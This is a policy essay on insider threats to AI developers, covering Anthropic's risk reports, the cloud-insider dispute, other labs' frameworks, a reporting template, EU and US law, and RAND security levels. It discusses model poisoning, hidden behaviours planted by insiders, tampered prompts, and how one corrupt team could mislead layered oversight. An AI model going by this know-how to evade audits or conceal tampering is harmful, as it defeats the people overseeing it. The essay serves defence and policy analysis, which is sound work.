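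Anthropic has tried some unusual checks on its disclosures. Before publishing the August report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 called the section it reviewed largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published the objection. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute for an outside auditor because Anthropic controls both its training and the documents it can read. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can demand an external audit of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

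### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI models. This led to a public dispute about who counts as an insider under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking that promise. The critic said that if a senior executive at one of the cloud companies approved a theft, that company's staff could get physical access to machines holding Claude's weights.

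A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply wherever the company runs its models, including in the cloud. Anthropic also said that its policy had put this threat out of scope in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders. On that reading, insiders include people at a cloud provider who have access to the relevant systems. An Anthropic employee cited CISA's definition of an insider, which includes people who are not on an organization's staff.

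The critic estimated that this reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. The Anthropic employee doubted the higher figure, saying that few people at the cloud companies have authorised access to the weights themselves, fewer than at Anthropic. But the policy refers more broadly to access to "systems that process model weights". The employee couldn't explain that wording and offered to press for something clearer.

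A broad definition of "insider" is right for listing who could do harm, and a cloud engineer clearly belongs on that list. But when a company uses the same definition to decide whom it won't defend against, each additional person it covers narrows the company's promise. An ordinary reader of the policy would probably not have guessed that it might exclude attacks by another company's executives.

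The critic considered such a theft unlikely, and there is no evidence that any cloud company has tried one. Anthropic defended the narrower promise by saying that, given its models' abilities at the time, it worried mainly about terrorists and other small groups, who would struggle to recruit anyone with access to the weights. That argument is reasonable for theft but weak for tampering, where Banerjee and Aarne worry most about states and insiders.

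### The other leading developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework briefly covers both kinds of attack. As quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misbehaving models. This is broader than Anthropic's wording because it has no exception for people with high access, but it is much less specific about what OpenAI would do to stop them.

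Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) describes precautions for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, so the threat is again the model. For theft, DeepMind matches its security recommendations to a RAND scale, with stronger protection for the weights of models that have more dangerous abilities.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, restricts access to its riskiest models to a small group of experts and calls for protection against hacking and theft. The restriction leaves an attacker fewer people to bribe, though Meta didn't present it as a defence against tampering. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 aims to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Theft is an odd priority given that xAI staff had changed Grok's prompt without approval twice that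 year. After the second incident, xAI promised in a separate statement to review and monitor prompt changes.

These documents mainly cover catastrophic risk, and companies may describe other controls elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, addresses some legal requirements in separate compliance documents. A company that doesn't mention bribed engineers may therefore still have defences against them, but the omission leaves a customer choosing between two developers with almost nothing to compare.

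### A proposal for reporting on insiders

Delaney and colleagues published a template in April 2026 that would fill much of this gap. They want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Developers can use such models for some time before outsiders see them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

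The template treats insiders as a threat separate from misbehaving AI, and sorts the evidence under three headings:

| Heading | What the developer would report about insiders | Why it matters for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more the internal model can help with dangerous tasks than public models can, and how easily staff can get around its safeguards | An insider may need AI help to build a hidden behaviour into a model |
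| Motive | How the company vets staff, its records of security violations, and statistics from its insider-risk programme | A rise in violations may be an early sign of trouble |
| Opportunity | The number of people at each level of access, monitoring and logs, and defences against outsiders who manipulate staff | Shows how many people an attacker could usefully approach |

The "means" here is the company's own model. Developers often keep versions without the usual safety filters for testing, and an employee with access to one has an assistant that the public can't get. Delaney and colleagues include poisoned training data and corrupted AI graders among the harms, so the proposal covers integrity attacks as well as theft.

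The headcounts would probably be the most useful figures, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone corrupt. To assess integrity risks, the developer should count the people who can change a model, its data or its instructions separately from those who can only read them. The developer should also count contractors. A count of employees with access to the weights would have missed the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

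Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, because details of the defences could help a malicious insider plan an attack. Confidentiality is right for some of this evidence. A published list of unmonitored systems would greatly help an attacker, and even one team's exact headcount might help someone decide where to start.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for general figures. An insider can often learn how many colleagues have access by working there, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from outsiders, who include attackers but also customers, journalists and researchers. If developers put everything in the annex, nobody outside government can tell whether a developer lets ten people or a thousand change its training data, or whether the number is rising. Rival developers can't learn from one another's mistakes, and the public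 must trust that the regulator read the annex and objected where it should have.

Under a better division, the developer would publish broad ranges, such as "between 10 and 50 people", and say whether they include contractors. It could also publish how often an independent team tests the controls, but keep the results confidential until it has fixed any weaknesses. The annex would also need protection, because a spy could use it to identify which AI staff are worth approaching, and the officials who read it could be bribed or threatened.

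### What the law requires

A rule can require human oversight without protecting the people who do it, so the table separates the two. "Reporting" protection means protection from retaliation by an employer, not from threats by criminals.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it does for the people who oversee |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Postponed to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products | Requires that they exist and have the training, authority and support they need |
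| EU AI Act, cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Postponed to the same dates | Protects the system, not the people |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Requires security for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, for companies that sign | Some vetting and training of staff, and reporting protection |
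| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reporting protection for some employees |
| White House order, September 2026 | In force | Nothing; it changes what agencies call AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Requires more overseers |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Article covers overseers who make honest mistakes and has no equivalent requirement for an overseer who has taken a bribe or is being blackmailed. A generous reading of the deployer's duty to give overseers "necessary support" could include protection from threats.

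Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that identifies faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks is important because the nurses in the Australian study rarely checked independently. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do some of the worst damage in those uses.

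Article 15 comes closest to naming an integrity attack, because it requires measures against poisoned data and poisoned models where appropriate. But its general duty covers only attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, and a bribed engineer is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party. The duty on poisoning has no such limit, so a regulator could apply it to poisoning by an insider. Neither Article would normally apply to the raters who help train a general chatbot, since being powerful doesn't make a chatbot a high-risk system.

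The code of practice is more direct. Companies that sign it promise to protect against insider threats, and Delaney and colleagues note that its definition of these includes sabotage by models. Its measures include background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and checks on training data for signs of tampering. The training could help a worker who receives a suspicious offer after passing the background check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025 and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

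California's SB 53 has the most relevant wording on tampering. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That covers a dishonest employee who alters a model as well as one who steals it. But it applies only to weights, and only before release, so it doesn't cover an edit to a live system prompt. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law requires a company to describe and follow its own plan but sets no minimum standard for it. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

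SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to METR has no clear protection. It also doesn't cover contractors, which excludes nearly all raters. EU law does protect workers at contractors and suppliers who report breaches, and this protection has applied to the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law offers much to a rater threatened by a criminal, because the employer hasn't broken any rule that the rater could report.

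The federal measures of September 2026 add little. The executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA signed a more substantial accord the same day. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives information from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

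An attacker trying to hide a tampered model from all four layers would have to deceive or corrupt more people, which is an improvement if each layer gathers some of its own evidence. If the auditor and the committee only read what the first team sends them, one corrupt team could mislead them all. Mascellino mentions no measure to protect any of these people from bribes or threats. The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves", though President Trump called the accord morally binding.

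An earlier order, dated 2 June 2026, may go further on insiders. It led to a voluntary scheme that lets companies give the government a model to test up to 30 days before release. In return, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies get confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. These requirements seem intended to protect a company's model from its testers, not to protect the testers or the company's own staff.

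### A scale for theft but not for tampering

RAND's 2024 study gave developers and governments a common way to discuss theft of weights. It defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker that each should probably stop:

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A skilled individual, or a group making little effort | $10,000 and several weeks |
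| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million, ten experts and several months |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | $10 million, a hundred experts and a year |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | $1 billion, a thousand experts and several years |

The scale is useful because it makes claims of "good security" testable. A company at level 3 should withstand most insiders who want to steal the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, which suggests that it doesn't fully reach level 3 despite the matching number.

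No generally accepted equivalent for integrity seems to have appeared since Banerjee and Aarne pointed out the gap, though parts of one exist. Developers who follow Britain's voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. In August 2025 NIST proposed AI additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue that contains its two-person rule. Neither document includes a scale for rating developers by the kind of insider they could withstand.

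RAND's levels wouldn't work here, because money is a poor measure of how hard it is to tamper with a model. An engineer with the right permission can change a prompt without spending anything, even at a company that an outsider might need a state-sized budget to break into. A scale for integrity could be based on who would have to cooperate. At the lowest level, one ordinary employee could make a lasting change without anyone noticing. At higher levels, an attacker would need two employees from different departments, and then also the chief executive and someone outside the company. The developer would need a separate grade for each channel, since it could protect the weights very well and still leave the rating guidelines exposed.

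Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write voluntary frameworks and that the US government organise exercises to test them. Intelligence staff would try to get into developers' systems, and private security companies would try to poison their models. The exercises could also include a fake bribe or a call from someone posing as an executive, if the company agreed in advance and nobody lost their job for falling for it. A regulator would learn more from the results than from a written promise, and the developer could publish its grade without revealing how the testers got in.
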